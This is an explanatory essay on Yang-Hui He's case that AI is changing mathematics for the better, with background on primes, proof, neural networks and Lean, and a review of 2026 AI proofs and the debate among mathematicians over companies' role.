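# Yang-Hui He's argument that AI is changing mathematics for the better

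## The interview and the ideas needed to follow it

A correct argument can settle a mathematical question for good. Until recently, people supplied nearly all of these arguments, and computers helped with long calculations. Over the past decade, researchers have also used artificial intelligence, first to look for patterns in mathematical data and later to write proofs. In 2026, AI systems settled several famous questions, including one that had been open since 1859. Mathematicians disagree about whether this is good for their subject.

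Yang-Hui He, a mathematical physicist at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, thinks AI is changing mathematics for the better. On 11 August 2026, Scientific American published Manon Bischoff's *Can AI make mathematics more human?*, an edited interview in which He explains how he came to use machine learning in his research and what he expects AI to do next.

### The publication and its date

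The interview has thirteen exchanges and first appeared in German in Spektrum der Wissenschaft, Scientific American's sister magazine. Scientific American used AI to help translate it, and its editors reviewed the result, so a single English phrase should not carry much weight. The statement that the transformation of mathematical work is "a good thing" comes from the magazine's subtitle. He says, more mildly, that "AI can benefit mathematical research."

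The date of the conversation matters because He makes forecasts in it. Scientific American printed no date for the German original, but He's answers narrow it down. He mentions a meeting in the "summer of 2025" at which mathematicians wrote hard problems to test AI. This was probably the weekend in Berkeley that the Financial Times' *Can ChatGPT win a Fields Medal?* (2025) placed in May of that year. He already knows how AI did on those problems within a month, and he speaks of "the past eight years" of work that began in 2017. He also treats an AI breakthrough on an important problem as still to come. These details suggest that the conversation took place between the second half of 2025 and the spring of 2026.

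When the English text came out in August 2026, one of its predictions had arguably already come true. In May, OpenAI had announced that its AI had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Schmitt (2026), in *Macht KI bald Mathematik ohne Menschen?*, an article in the University of Vienna's magazine, calls this the first known case of an impressive mathematical achievement by an AI. In September, it was announced that AI had helped to solve part of the problem of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers on 372 open problems on 6 October, and news came on 20 November that a mathematician at Anthropic had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI.

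### Yang-Hui He and his claims

Yang-Hui He trained as a physicist. According to the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' *Yang-Hui He*, he studied physics at Princeton and mathematics at Cambridge, earned a doctorate in mathematical physics at MIT, and worked at the University of Pennsylvania and then at Oxford. He is a professor at the University of London, holds a chair at Nankai University in China and tutors at Merton College, Oxford.

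He worked for years on string theory, in which particles are tiny vibrating strings and space has more than three dimensions. String theorists suppose that the extra dimensions are curled up, too small to notice, into shapes called Calabi-Yau manifolds. Physicists keep large datasets of the many candidate shapes. In 2017, awake at night with a newborn son, He took an online course in machine learning and tried a simple neural network on this data. On his college page, *Professor Yang-Hui He*, he says he helped establish the field of "AI for Mathematics" that year.

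He has promoted these methods to colleagues ever since, though with some unease about the newest ones. Harris (2025), in *Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians?*, reported a panel discussion in Heidelberg at which He marvelled that generative AI does mathematics so well without understanding any, and then asked, "Where is our place?" The interview with Bischoff has none of that worry. He makes six main claims in it:

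- Neural networks can find structure in mathematical data, although they know no geometry.
- AI gives mathematicians from different fields a common language.
- AI will soon solve important open problems.
- Knowing the answer matters more than who proves it.
- People remain indispensable for interpreting results and deciding which of them are interesting.
- AI is a library in which no mathematical work is lost.

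### Conjecture, proof and counterexample

Judging these claims requires knowing what mathematicians count as an answer, which the history of prime numbers shows well. A prime is a whole number above 1 whose only whole-number divisors are 1 and itself. There are four primes below 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7), 25 below 100 and 168 below 1,000, so they become rarer as the numbers grow. In 1792 or 1793 Carl Friedrich Gauss, then about fifteen, studied printed tables of primes and noticed that near a large number x, roughly one number in every ln x is prime. The natural logarithm, ln x, is the power to which 2.718... must be raised to get x. Near a thousand, about one number in 7 is prime, and near a million, about one in 14.

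Adding up these densities from 2 to x gives an estimate for π(x), the number of primes up to x:

π(x) ≈ ∫₂ˣ dt / ln t

A cruder version is x / ln x. The table below compares both with the true count. Its last row is far beyond the range of Gauss's tables.

| x | Primes up to x | x / ln x | Gauss's integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 168 | 145 | 177 |
| 1,000,000 | 78,498 | 72,382 | 78,627 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 50,847,534 | 48,254,942 | 50,849,234 |

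At a billion, the integral is off by about 1,700 in 50 million. Still, Gauss had only a conjecture, a statement that people have reason to believe but have not proved. The conjecture is that the true count divided by the estimate approaches 1 as x grows. A table can't prove this, because it covers only finitely many of the infinitely many values of x.

A proof closes this gap. It is a chain of logical steps that ends in the statement itself, and each step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. In 1896, about a century after Gauss made his conjecture, Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin each proved it, and it is now called the prime number theorem. Yang-Hui He concedes in *AI-driven research in pure mathematics and theoretical physics* that AI looks like an odd tool for such a subject. Experimental scientists fit models to data and accept error bars, while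 mathematicians demand rigorous definitions and derivations.

A counterexample, by contrast, is a single case that shows a general statement to be false. The formula n² + n + 41 gives 41, 43 and 47 for n = 0, 1 and 2, and it keeps giving primes up to n = 39. Anyone might conjecture that it always does. But n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41, so the conjecture is false.

Forty good cases are not many, and Gauss's own estimate shows that even far more can mislead. In 1914 John Littlewood proved that the true count of primes overtakes the integral infinitely often, yet the integral is slightly too high in every row of the table and in every other table of primes that anyone has computed. The lowest known region where the count overtakes the integral lies near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶, a number with 317 digits, so no list of primes will ever reach it. A pattern can therefore hold in all the data that people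 or machines will ever examine and still fail. This seriously limits any method that starts from data, including He's. Such a method can suggest what to prove, but somebody or something must then prove it.

Bernhard Riemann stated the Riemann hypothesis in 1859 as a claim about the points at which the zeta function equals zero. It implies that the error in Gauss's estimate can grow no faster than a constant times √x · ln x. Yang-Hui He had hoped for a proof for some time. "I really want to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis," he told the Heidelberg audience in September 2025, as Harris reported, and a proof came fourteen months later.

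### Neural networks, language models and Lean

A neural network is a program that learns from examples to predict an output from an input, by adjusting numerical weights. The smallest possible network has one weight, and it can be trained on Gauss's primes. The input is the number of zeros in a power of ten, and the output is the average gap between primes near that power. Two examples are enough. The gap is about 6.9 near 1,000 (three zeros) and about 13.8 near 1,000,000 (six zeros). The network multiplies its input by a weight w. If w starts at 1, the predictions are 3 and 6, both too low. The training procedure raises w slightly, compares the predictions with the true gaps again, and repeats until the errors are almost zero, when w is about 2.3. For a billion, which was not among the examples, the network now predicts a gap of 9 × 2.3 = 20.7, which is correct.

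In a sense the small network has found Gauss's rule, since the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3. But the network contains only that number, and a person has to recognise it as a logarithm, state the general conjecture and look for a reason. Networks in practical use have thousands to many billions of weights, in layers that feed into one another. They can fit patterns far more complicated than a straight line, but reading a rule off their weights is also harder. The 2017 experiment used a simple network of this kind.

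A large language model, such as Claude or GPT, is a very large neural network trained on text. It first learns to predict what comes next. For example, after the words "the square root of 49 is", a well-trained model gives a high probability to "7". Developers then train it further to follow instructions, reason at length in words and use tools such as a calculator or a programming language. Such a model can write out a proof of the prime number theorem in ordinary mathematical English when asked.

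The trouble is that a fluent proof may have a hole in it. Human proofs have the same weakness, and experts can spend months checking a long one. Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura began to develop at Microsoft Research in 2013, takes over the checking. In Lean one can state Euclid's theorem that the primes never run out like this:

`theorem exists_infinite_primes (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, n ≤ p ∧ Nat.Prime p`

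In words, for every natural number n there is a prime p that is at least as large as n. The author writes the proof below this line. One version multiplies all the numbers from 1 to n, adds 1, and takes the smallest prime factor of the result. That prime must be larger than n, because dividing the result by any number from 2 to n leaves a remainder of 1. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows, and reports an error if the author forgets a case.

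Formalizing a statement or a proof means rewriting it in such a language. Scientific American's *AI Will Become Mathematicians' 'Co-Pilot'* describes how mathematicians have broken ever larger areas of their subject into individual components for this purpose. In the mid-2000s, Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues formalized a proof of the prime number theorem in Isabelle, an older system of the same type. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) explains that formalizing also lets a group split a problem into small chunks, solve them one by one and put them back together, confident that every piece is correct. The checker applies the same test to each piece, whether a stranger or an AI wrote it.

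Lean cannot check whether the statement at the top is the one its author meant. If someone types `2 ≤ p` instead of `n ≤ p` in the line above, the theorem states only that some prime is 2 or larger. Lean will accept a proof of it, and that proof will be correct but worthless. Anyone relying on a formalized result must still read the statement and the definitions behind it, though not the proof.

Yang-Hui He sorts the uses of AI in mathematics into three categories that fit these tools. *Mathematics* (He, 2025), a survey for the journal of the Dutch mathematical society, lists them as theorem-proving, conjecture formulation and language processing. In his seminar slides, *AI-assisted Theoretical Discovery* (2026), he calls theorem-proving "bottom-up" because it builds mathematics from its logical foundations, as in Lean. He calls conjecture formulation "top-down", meaning the intuitive work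 that Gauss did with his tables and that he himself does with neural networks. He calls language processing, which is done by language models, "meta-mathematics". Most of his own results come from the top-down side, while the breakthroughs of 2026 were mainly proofs and disproofs. His forecast that AI would soon solve important problems therefore went well beyond the work that had made his reputation.

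### Three positions on AI in mathematics

Yang-Hui He argues that mathematicians should welcome AI because it brings them answers, which people will still have to interpret and judge. Shing-Tung Yau, the Fields medallist after whom Calabi-Yau manifolds are partly named, holds a similar view. In Xinhua's *丘成桐：我一点都不担心AI会代替人类* (2026), Yau advises young people to let AI solve a problem and then work out why the solution is right.

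Critics hold that AI companies are harming mathematics by producing proofs faster than anyone can understand them and by controlling the machines that produce them. Peter Sarnak of Princeton voices both concerns in Xinhua's *Acclaimed mathematician stresses human understanding of math in AI era* (2026), but he also counts the result on the Riemann hypothesis as a victory for the people who build and work with the machines. Bischoff, who interviewed He, also sides with the critics in *Schöne neue Mathematik-Welt*, a column on the October release that calls OpenAI's hundreds of proofs worthless as long as nobody has understood them.

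Others take a position between these two and want AI in mathematics on mathematicians' terms, as an aid to understanding. Avigad, in a 2025 essay summarised in SciLogs' *The Mathematician's Essay*, expects a new era of discovery if scientists use AI to improve and understand their mathematical models, but a retreat from science if they bypass mathematics and leave the conclusions to an oracle. Ananyo Bhattacharya, the chief science writer at Yang-Hui He's institute, likewise welcomes tools that check proofs, suggest ideas or remove drudgery, provided they do not replace understanding.

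## He's case for welcoming AI

Yang-Hui He has never set out his case as a formal argument. He gives his reasons piecemeal, in his answers to Bischoff and in talks and essays since 2024. In their strongest form they run like this:

1. Mathematicians want above all to know the answers to their questions.
2. AI will find many more answers than people would find alone, and sooner.
3. It matters little who or what finds an answer.
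4. People will still have to interpret the answers and decide which of them are interesting.
5. That work is worth doing, even for someone who no longer proves theorems.
6. Mathematics loses nothing of comparable value along the way.

Mathematicians should therefore welcome AI.

He's conclusion follows only if mathematics loses nothing of comparable value, which he never states. AI could settle hundreds of problems and still do harm if it destroyed something that mattered more. Musser reports in *When AI Can Do It All* that Maia Fraser of the University of Ottawa warned of one possible loss on the Heidelberg panel of September 2025, that society's support for mathematical research might not survive automation. The audience raised another in a poll, that students who rely on AI may never learn the core skills.

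Only some of these premises are factual. The premises about how many answers AI will find and whether people will still have to interpret them are forecasts, which can be checked against what happens. The claims that answers matter most, that authorship matters little and that interpretation is worth a career are value judgements. The premise about losses is partly factual and partly a value judgement, because it depends on what changes and how much that matters. Someone can therefore accept every AI proof of 2026 as correct and still think that mathematics is worse off.

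### What counts as an answer

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be valuable whoever found it, because many theorems assume that the hypothesis is true. *AI-driven research in pure mathematics and theoretical physics*, He's 2024 survey, puts the number of theorems that rely on it in the tens of thousands. A proof would make all of them unconditional at once. Lean similarly lets users type `sorry` in place of a missing proof and continue working. Everything that depends on the missing proof becomes a full theorem when someone supplies it.

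He told Bischoff, "I just want to know the answers," which could mean either the proofs or only the verdicts on whether statements are true or false. But in Heidelberg, Musser reports, he wanted to see the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, whether it came from God, an oracle or the mind of Terence Tao, the Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles.

His 2024 survey suggests that he needs the more demanding meaning. He wrote that a doctor can make do with a black box, because curing the patient matters more than knowing the exact mechanism, but a theorist can't, because a theorist's job is to understand and to question. If that is right, a flood of answers is good for mathematics only if people eventually manage to follow the proofs, and trying to follow them isn't enough.

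### Bottom-up, top-down and meta-mathematics

The forecast that AI will supply the answers developed from his scheme of three directions. He started with two, bottom-up and top-down, and added meta-mathematics when language models improved.

The classic work of bottom-up mathematics is *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell, as He notes, reached 1 + 1 = 2 on page 362. In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw built a program that proved some of the book's theorems. The modern counterpart is Mathlib, a library of mathematics that volunteers have written in Lean. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London recruited a couple of hundred undergraduates a year to type in the standard undergraduate curriculum. A computer can treat such a library as a game in which the known theorems are the position, the rules of logic are the legal moves, and a proof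 is a sequence of moves that reaches the desired statement. Finding a proof is difficult because the number of possible sequences is enormous.

He illustrates the top-down search for patterns with three endless lists of zeros and ones, which have one entry for each whole number from 1 upwards:

- The first list has a 1 for every multiple of 3, so it begins 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1.
- The second has a 1 for every prime, so it begins 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1.
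- The third has a 1 for every number with an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. The number 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 gets a 1, and 10 = 2 × 5 gets a 0.

A learning program takes 100 consecutive entries and has to predict the next one. It trains on many such stretches and is then tested on new ones. In the version on his 2026 seminar slides, He used 50,000 stretches and balanced the primes against the non-primes so that the program could not score well by always guessing "not prime". It was always right on multiples of 3. It was right about 80% of the time on primes, perhaps because it had found some version of the ancient method of crossing out multiples. It did no better than chance on the list of prime factors. That failure is also informative, because under one form of the Riemann hypothesis, odd and even stay almost as evenly balanced in this list as heads and tails do in fair coin tosses.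 A program that beat chance might therefore have pointed to a new approach to the problem.

In meta-mathematics, AI learns from what mathematicians have written, without using the logic or the data. In 2018 He, Vishnu Jejjala and Brent Nelson used only the titles of about a million physics papers to train Word2Vec, a simple neural network that turns each word into a list of numbers according to the words that appear near it. These lists can be added together, and one of the resulting sums was "string theory + Calabi-Yau = M-theory + G2". This makes sense because M-theory is an eleven-dimensional relative of string theory, and physicists curl up its extra dimensions into shapes called G2 manifolds, much as they use Calabi-Yau manifolds in string theory.

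In 2024 he still thought little of this direction as a way of doing mathematics. He wrote that language models had no "understanding" and merely put words in the right order. ChatGPT could differentiate a function, but it did no better than a random guess when asked for the twentieth digit of 7/11. (The digits alternate between 6 and 3, so the answer is 3.) In *The AI Mathematician*, his slides for a conference in Durham, Yang-Hui He (2024) marked both formal proof and language models "won't say much" and devoted most of the talk to patterns in data.

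Two years later, Yang-Hui He (2026) says that language models have absorbed the other two directions. His essay *Calabi-Yau at 50*, which grew out of a September talk at Tsinghua University in Beijing, attributes this to several changes that matured together. The most important for proofs is a new training method, which brings the bottom-up direction into the third. The model writes a proof in Lean, and Lean accepts or rejects it. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce proofs that Lean accepts. No person has to grade the attempts, so the cycle can run as often as the developers can pay for.

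The models can also now use Python or a computer algebra program for arithmetic. Several copies can work together, with one writing a proof, another checking it and a third reviewing that check. Developers now let a model use far more computing power on a hard question than before. Buzzard's project to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which began in 2024 with a grant for several years, shows the effect. Yang-Hui He reports that in September 2026 Claude completed the formalization in eleven days, in about fourteen million lines of Lean, though by a somewhat different route from the one Buzzard's team is following.

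"Swallowed" overstates what has happened to the top-down direction. Language models have taken over its tools, since they can now run experiments on mathematical data themselves. But He said in November 2025 that the purpose of top-down work is to find interesting problems, and a year later he still knew of no major conjecture by an AI that passes the Birch test, his own standard for such discoveries. The merger therefore strongly supports his forecast about answers, but it is much weaker evidence that AI can find the questions. His claim that people will keep a role depends on this gap between answering questions and finding them.

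### Bach, Shakespeare and the oracle

When Bischoff asked what would be left for people, He replied that he didn't compose Bach's music, but he can listen to it all day and be deeply moved, and that it can be the same with mathematics.

This argument works well for authorship. Mathematicians already admire far more theorems than they have proved, and they don't like the prime number theorem any less because they learned it a century after its proof. The argument is weaker when applied to mathematicians' work. People can be moved by Bach without training, but they aren't paid to listen. Only people who can follow a long proof enjoy it, and they usually learned to follow proofs by writing some of their own.

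His other comparison gives mathematicians more to do. Skuse reports in *Mathematicians’ New Best Friend?* that He, speaking in Heidelberg, quoted a friend from an English department who had pointed out that English professors write commentary on Shakespeare. If AI one day proved the Riemann hypothesis by itself, mathematicians could likewise write about how to make sense of the proof. "In some sense, mathematicians become priests to oracles," he said. In his November 2025 essay, He added that these priests would interpret the results for the rest of humanity, and compared them with the philosophers who have spent centuries on Plato.

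The image seems to conflict with something he wrote a year later: "Accuracy without interpretation is an oracle, and an oracle is not mathematics." He was writing about his own 2017 network, which predicted Hodge numbers, the whole numbers that describe the shape of a Calabi-Yau manifold, but gave no reasons. The two remarks are consistent if the oracle of the future delivers proofs. A priest can study, simplify and explain the steps of a proof, whereas a bare prediction leaves nothing to interpret. His argument therefore depends on AI that shows its reasoning in a form people can use, and it weakens as the proofs get longer and stranger.

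Fraser objected to the whole picture, saying on the panel that AI will leave people out of the loop only if they choose to take themselves out. He, by contrast, mostly treats automation as something on its way, and asks how mathematicians should feel about it and what they will do afterwards. If people can choose the pace and form of automation, then showing that AI brings more answers is not enough. One also has to compare it with a slower or more selective use of AI, which might bring most of the answers with fewer drawbacks.

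### How his view moved

His values have hardly changed since 2024, but his forecasts have changed a great deal. In his 2024 survey, He wrote that human theorists were in no danger of losing their jobs in the foreseeable future, and he warned against both too much enthusiasm and too much fear. He also recommended formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The proof runs to some 10,000 pages, and he expected formalizing it to take several years. His autumn 2026 essay already cites a Lean version that the company Axiom Math posted in October.

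He was just as cautious about when machines would overtake people. In 2020 the computer scientist Christian Szegedy extrapolated from chess and Go to predict that computers would surpass people at proving theorems by 2030. Yang-Hui He called this view "over-optimistic" on his Durham slides, but now says it appears to have been conservative.

His tone changed in 2025. After the Berkeley weekend that May, he described "a general feeling of awe" to the Financial Times. At a panel in Heidelberg in September, he asked, "Where is our place?" This may not have been a change of heart, since the moderator had asked the panellists both what excited them about AI and what concerned them. Harris reported that he also called himself a "fanatic" for these methods there, and said that if mathematicians had to become priests to oracles in return for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so be it. He also thought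 that AI had a long way to go.

Two months later, He wrote that complete automation would need AI that finds new problems, proves the results in a form that a computer can check, and judges what they mean for the subject as a whole. He considered that still "quite far" off, but found it frightening that AI was already close to tackling open problems.

Burtsev, He and colleagues (2026) take a more reassuring view in *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics*, a commentary Nature published on 11 June. They divide research into setting the agenda, making ideas precise, proposing conjectures, and solving and verifying. They think AI is furthest along in verifying and weakest in setting the agenda, because it lacks "taste", a sense of where a question comes from and why it is timely. They call the state of the art limited, even after the disproof of Erdős's conjecture the month before.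 In their view, people continue to make the decisive creative leaps, and AI will extend their reach as the telescope extended their sight.

In the interview with Bischoff, which probably predates this commentary, He makes bolder predictions about what AI will soon solve and is just as confident that people will remain indispensable.

By the autumn he thought both reviews were out of date. He finished *Calabi-Yau at 50* after OpenAI's October release but apparently before the news about the Riemann hypothesis, since he says the hypothesis's Lean version still has `sorry` where the proof should be. He calls 2026 perhaps the most significant year in mathematics since Euclid. He is also more critical than before. He complains that OpenAI "literally dumped" its papers without checking them all or putting everything into Lean, and says they range from work worthy of a Fields Medal to claims that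 are wrong.

He also reports his colleagues' alarm. One of his new slides pairs David Hilbert's 1930 motto, "We must know, we will know", with a line from a recent talk by Tao: "We have to slow down." Tao had been one of the most influential supporters of AI in mathematics. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, used to answer He's enthusiasm with calm counterexamples over lunch at Merton College. After the release, Wiles told him, "I think I have chosen a good time to retire."

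Despite all this, he is confident of four points. The three directions have merged into one, in which mathematicians use language models to generate guesses, data to test them and Lean to check the proofs. Mathematicians are shifting their trust from human referees to Lean, which he welcomes. People must still decide which questions are worth asking. Finally, AI can solve problems, even open ones, faster than people can, but it is not yet known whether it can create new problems, conjectures and fields.

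The claim that people must decide what is worth asking looks the least secure of these. His evidence is that the most striking results of summer 2026 all began with mathematicians who cared about the question, but this is little evidence about who will be able to choose the questions in 2030. He does not rule out a change himself. Some of his colleagues think AI can never be creative enough to open up a new field, but he is "more neutral" because he thinks solving open problems already takes creativity.

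He also has a reply in case people lose this role. In what he calls the absolute worst case, AI does everything, from posing the problem to rewriting the paper until people can digest it. Even then, He thinks, human mathematics should still have value, as commentary on Shakespeare and Plato does. In 2025 he joked that mathematics would become more like the humanities in the far future, and he now writes that this future "does not seem so far". This is a bigger retreat than it sounds from his forecast in the interview that people would be needed, which could turn out to be wrong. No new theorem can refute the claim that human mathematics is worthwhile, but that claim gives a university much less reason to employ mathematicians.

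### His stakes in AI

Yang-Hui He has a personal stake in the success of AI in mathematics. He has written about 100 papers with its help since 2017, as well as a textbook on the subject. He is editor-in-chief of *AI in Mathematics and Theoretical Physics*, which World Scientific launched in 2023 as the *International Journal of Data Science in the Mathematical Sciences* and relaunched under its current name in 2026. In his latest essay, he invites readers to submit papers to the journal. His seminar slides include advertisements for a series and a fellowship at his institute that bear the names of two outside organisations, Nebius and Cognia. Thore Graepel, one of his co-authors on the Nature commentary, works at Google DeepMind, and the authors declare competing interests.

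He was also paid for contributing to the benchmark he cites as evidence. The research organisation Epoch AI paid his expenses for the Berkeley weekend, where he helped to write problems for its FrontierMath test, and he received $1,500 for one that the AI could not solve, according to the Financial Times. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, and Epoch had apologised that January for not disclosing this at first. In the interview, he says the participants accepted confidentiality agreements and gave up publications because they believe that AI can benefit mathematics, but he doesn't mention the payment.

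None of this makes his argument wrong, and $1,500 is a small sum for a new research-level problem. If his interests had influenced his forecasts, we would expect the forecasts to be too optimistic, but they were mostly too cautious. He called 2030 over-optimistic, and in 2024 he expected formalization to take years.

His position rests on an important unstated premise, that mathematics loses nothing of comparable value. An established professor, especially one who made his name by finding patterns, risks little by saying that he needn't be the one to prove the theorems. Some people in the Heidelberg audience still had their careers ahead of them. Skuse reports that one young researcher asked whether institutions would now spend less on recruiting and training people for research. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University was unsure whether AI would affect hiring, while Fraser was certain that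 it would affect the job market.

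## The case that AI companies are harming mathematics

Most critics accept that AI can now prove important theorems. They reject Yang-Hui He's unstated premise that mathematics loses nothing of comparable value. Some object to AI in mathematics as such, while others object only to what companies do with it. Companies could address some of the second group's concerns by opening their models or crediting their sources, but neither would help someone who wanted to find the proof herself.

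### Work that mathematicians like doing

On 10 June 2026, Boston Review published *Knowledge Collapse* by Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University. Harris begins with two Belgian colleagues. Stefaan Vaes, accepting a prize from Queen Mathilde, told her that mathematicians do mathematics "because we like it". Pierre Deligne chose the profession when he learned that "one could earn one's living by playing". Harris therefore sees mathematical research as one of the last examples of unalienated labour, work that people do for its own sake and on their own terms, but he worries that it may not stay that way for long.

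Michael Harris also reports an argument circulating among mathematicians that because AI solved Go, and Go and mathematics are both games, AI will solve mathematics. The argument uses "game" in two senses. Go has fixed rules and a winner, so a program can beat everyone at it. When Deligne talks about playing, he means something closer to exploring, which has no winner.

A machine could still take away other people's reasons to pay mathematicians to explore. In the essay, Michael Harris estimates that the market value of the companies in this business would fund 200 doctoral students in mathematics every year for 500 years. American graduate programmes had just lost about 200 places to cuts. Horgan's *AI Ain't Gonna Save Higher Ed* cites another detail from the essay, that a firm called Handshake AI offered Harris between $185 and $400 an hour to help train a model to read and summarise scientific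 papers.

Pleasure is a weak reason for anyone else to support mathematics. Boston Review's *Knowledge Collapse* (2026) acknowledges that mathematicians therefore tend to give their aim a more respectable name, "understanding". Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that understanding should matter to outsiders too, because people who lack it often can't work out what they need to know, so they can't simply get answers from someone else and skip the reasons. If Cohn is right, answers that nobody understands are also less useful. Yang-Hui He came close to this view in 2024, when he wrote that a theorist can't make do with a black box.

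### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier-Stokes problem. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who was caught up in the dispute that followed, called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". Deep Blue, an IBM computer, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

Three days later, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories range from Deligne, who won in 1978, to Yu Deng, who won in 2026, and include Peter Scholze, Maryna Viazovska, James Maynard and Tao. Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch *Transformation* reported on 17 September that more than 7,400 researchers had endorsed the declaration. The more measured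 Leiden Declaration, published in June, had attracted fewer signatures in over three months.

The medallists' main argument is about the purpose of famous problems. In the past, a solution was a reliable sign that somebody had found new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying it, ideally until a student could learn it from a textbook, and a few of the ideas eventually became tools that everyone uses. AI companies treat the same problems as a benchmark of how capable their models are. A model can solve a problem without producing new ideas or leading to any of this later work. Economists call a similar effect Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it directly. The medallists fear that mass-produced verdicts of true or false "could destroy fertile ground".

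They write that AI could enhance and accelerate real mathematical study, and that the outcome depends largely on the people who control it. They call on mathematicians, companies and society to deal with these issues urgently, but make no specific demands, such as a ban or rules for publication.

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU in Munich, was "completely dissatisfied" with this. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Doğan points out that nobody should have expected corporations to share mathematicians' goals. Universities and journals have also rewarded output for decades by counting papers and citations, and it would be strange to blame machines for getting good at producing it. Doğan thinks twenty-five Fields medallists could have pushed to change those rewards and wasted the chance. This is a fair criticism of the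 declaration, but it hardly clears the companies. If universities already count papers too eagerly, a machine that writes hundreds of them makes the habit more damaging.

Timothy Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, disagrees with the main argument. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. He leans towards the problem-solving end, and doesn't want to tell a large fraction of the profession that its temperament is wrong. On his view, Yang-Hui He's "I just want to know the answers" is a respectable attitude for a mathematician. Gowers nevertheless agrees that mathematics is in a crisis. He discloses that OpenAI has given him free and early access to models but has never paid him.

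Tao's signature drew particular attention. A few months earlier he had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI, and he had organised a workshop that the company funded. He doesn't regret this, but he wrote that week that the situation had "deteriorated markedly". Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that Tao now sees companies racing to build powerful, autonomous AI regardless of its value to society.

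### The Association for Human Mathematics

Younger mathematicians had already gone further. Quanta Magazine reports that over the summer Tasmin Chu, a graduate student at Caltech, called for a boycott of the use of AI to prove new theorems. Max Weinreich of Baruch College in New York then argued for "total opposition to the use of artificial intelligence in mathematics". But a complete boycott looked unlikely, because many mathematicians, perhaps most, were coming to rely on the best models in their research.

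The Association for Human Mathematics started in the same week as the medallists' declaration, although its founders had begun work before the Navier-Stokes news. It aims to protect mathematics "as a human endeavor against the threat of artificial intelligence" and to keep the profession independent of corporate interests. It accuses the AI industry of using mathematics to advertise its products. Unlike the medallists, it also objects to the tools themselves. It argues that mathematical progress needs expertise that people acquire by writing and thinking carefully, and that automation undermines both. Its members also don't want to be complicit in the industry's environmental and economic effects. They have set up working groups to draft policies.

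The association condemned OpenAI's October release the next day in the *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026). "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," it wrote. It rejected OpenAI's claim that the release advances mathematics, and called the publication of over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power". It urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

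Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, thought the sentence about not asking deserved the mockery it got online. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) imagines G. H. Hardy making the same complaint to Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian mathematician who sent him pages of formulas in 1913. Aaronson argues that mathematical problems are there for anyone to solve, even a hated corporation. He sees no argument that holding back would serve the public, as opposed to mathematicians' careers. He adds that nobody could enforce such restraint, since anyone with a GPT or Claude subscription will soon have the same capabilities.

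He is right about enforcement and that mathematicians have never needed permission to work on a problem. But his paraphrase, that no one should "spoil our fun", is unfair to the association, which appeals to the public interest in trustworthy research. Cohn's point about understanding and usefulness is a better argument for the association's position than the one it made. The comparison with Ramanujan also helps the critics a little. Hardy brought Ramanujan to Cambridge, questioned him and worked with him for years. After the October release, by Aaronson's own account, hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs, and outsiders couldn't question the model that had written them.

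Aaronson defends the companies only on some points. He wants mathematicians to hold "the AI companies' feet to the fire" and to keep human understanding at the centre of the subject.

### Closed models and missing information

Researchers had complained about secrecy before the October release. After OpenAI disproved Erdős's conjecture in May, Michael Harris and two other researchers, Ochigame and Martin, gave a press interview, which the blog New Savanna (2026) quotes. Ochigame objected that OpenAI had made a flashy video but disclosed nothing about its methods, prompts, training data or computing power. Martin added that the public doesn't hear about the model's failures, and thought that OpenAI had spent a great deal of resources on Erdős's problems and got lucky with one.

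This is an objection to how companies behave. An open model with published prompts would meet it, however many theorems the model proved.

The most official version came from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). According to AGMAI, OpenAI approached some mathematicians about an external advisory board, and the mathematicians set up an independent, unpaid group of nine instead. Gowers is a member, and so is Martin Hairer, who did sign the medallists' declaration. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) writes that apart from confidentiality, the members have accepted no limits on what they say in public. After more than 600 mathematicians answered its survey, the group published its recommendations in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). Before giving any advice on releasing results, it asked companies "to stop testing advanced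 mathematical problems on proprietary models".

OpenAI took the advice on releasing results but refused this request. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI replies that it must keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics and other sciences to develop better tools for scientists. That explains why it tests models on mathematics, but not why it needs famous open problems. Unpublished problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, would be enough until they become too easy, though OpenAI could argue that they already are for its model.

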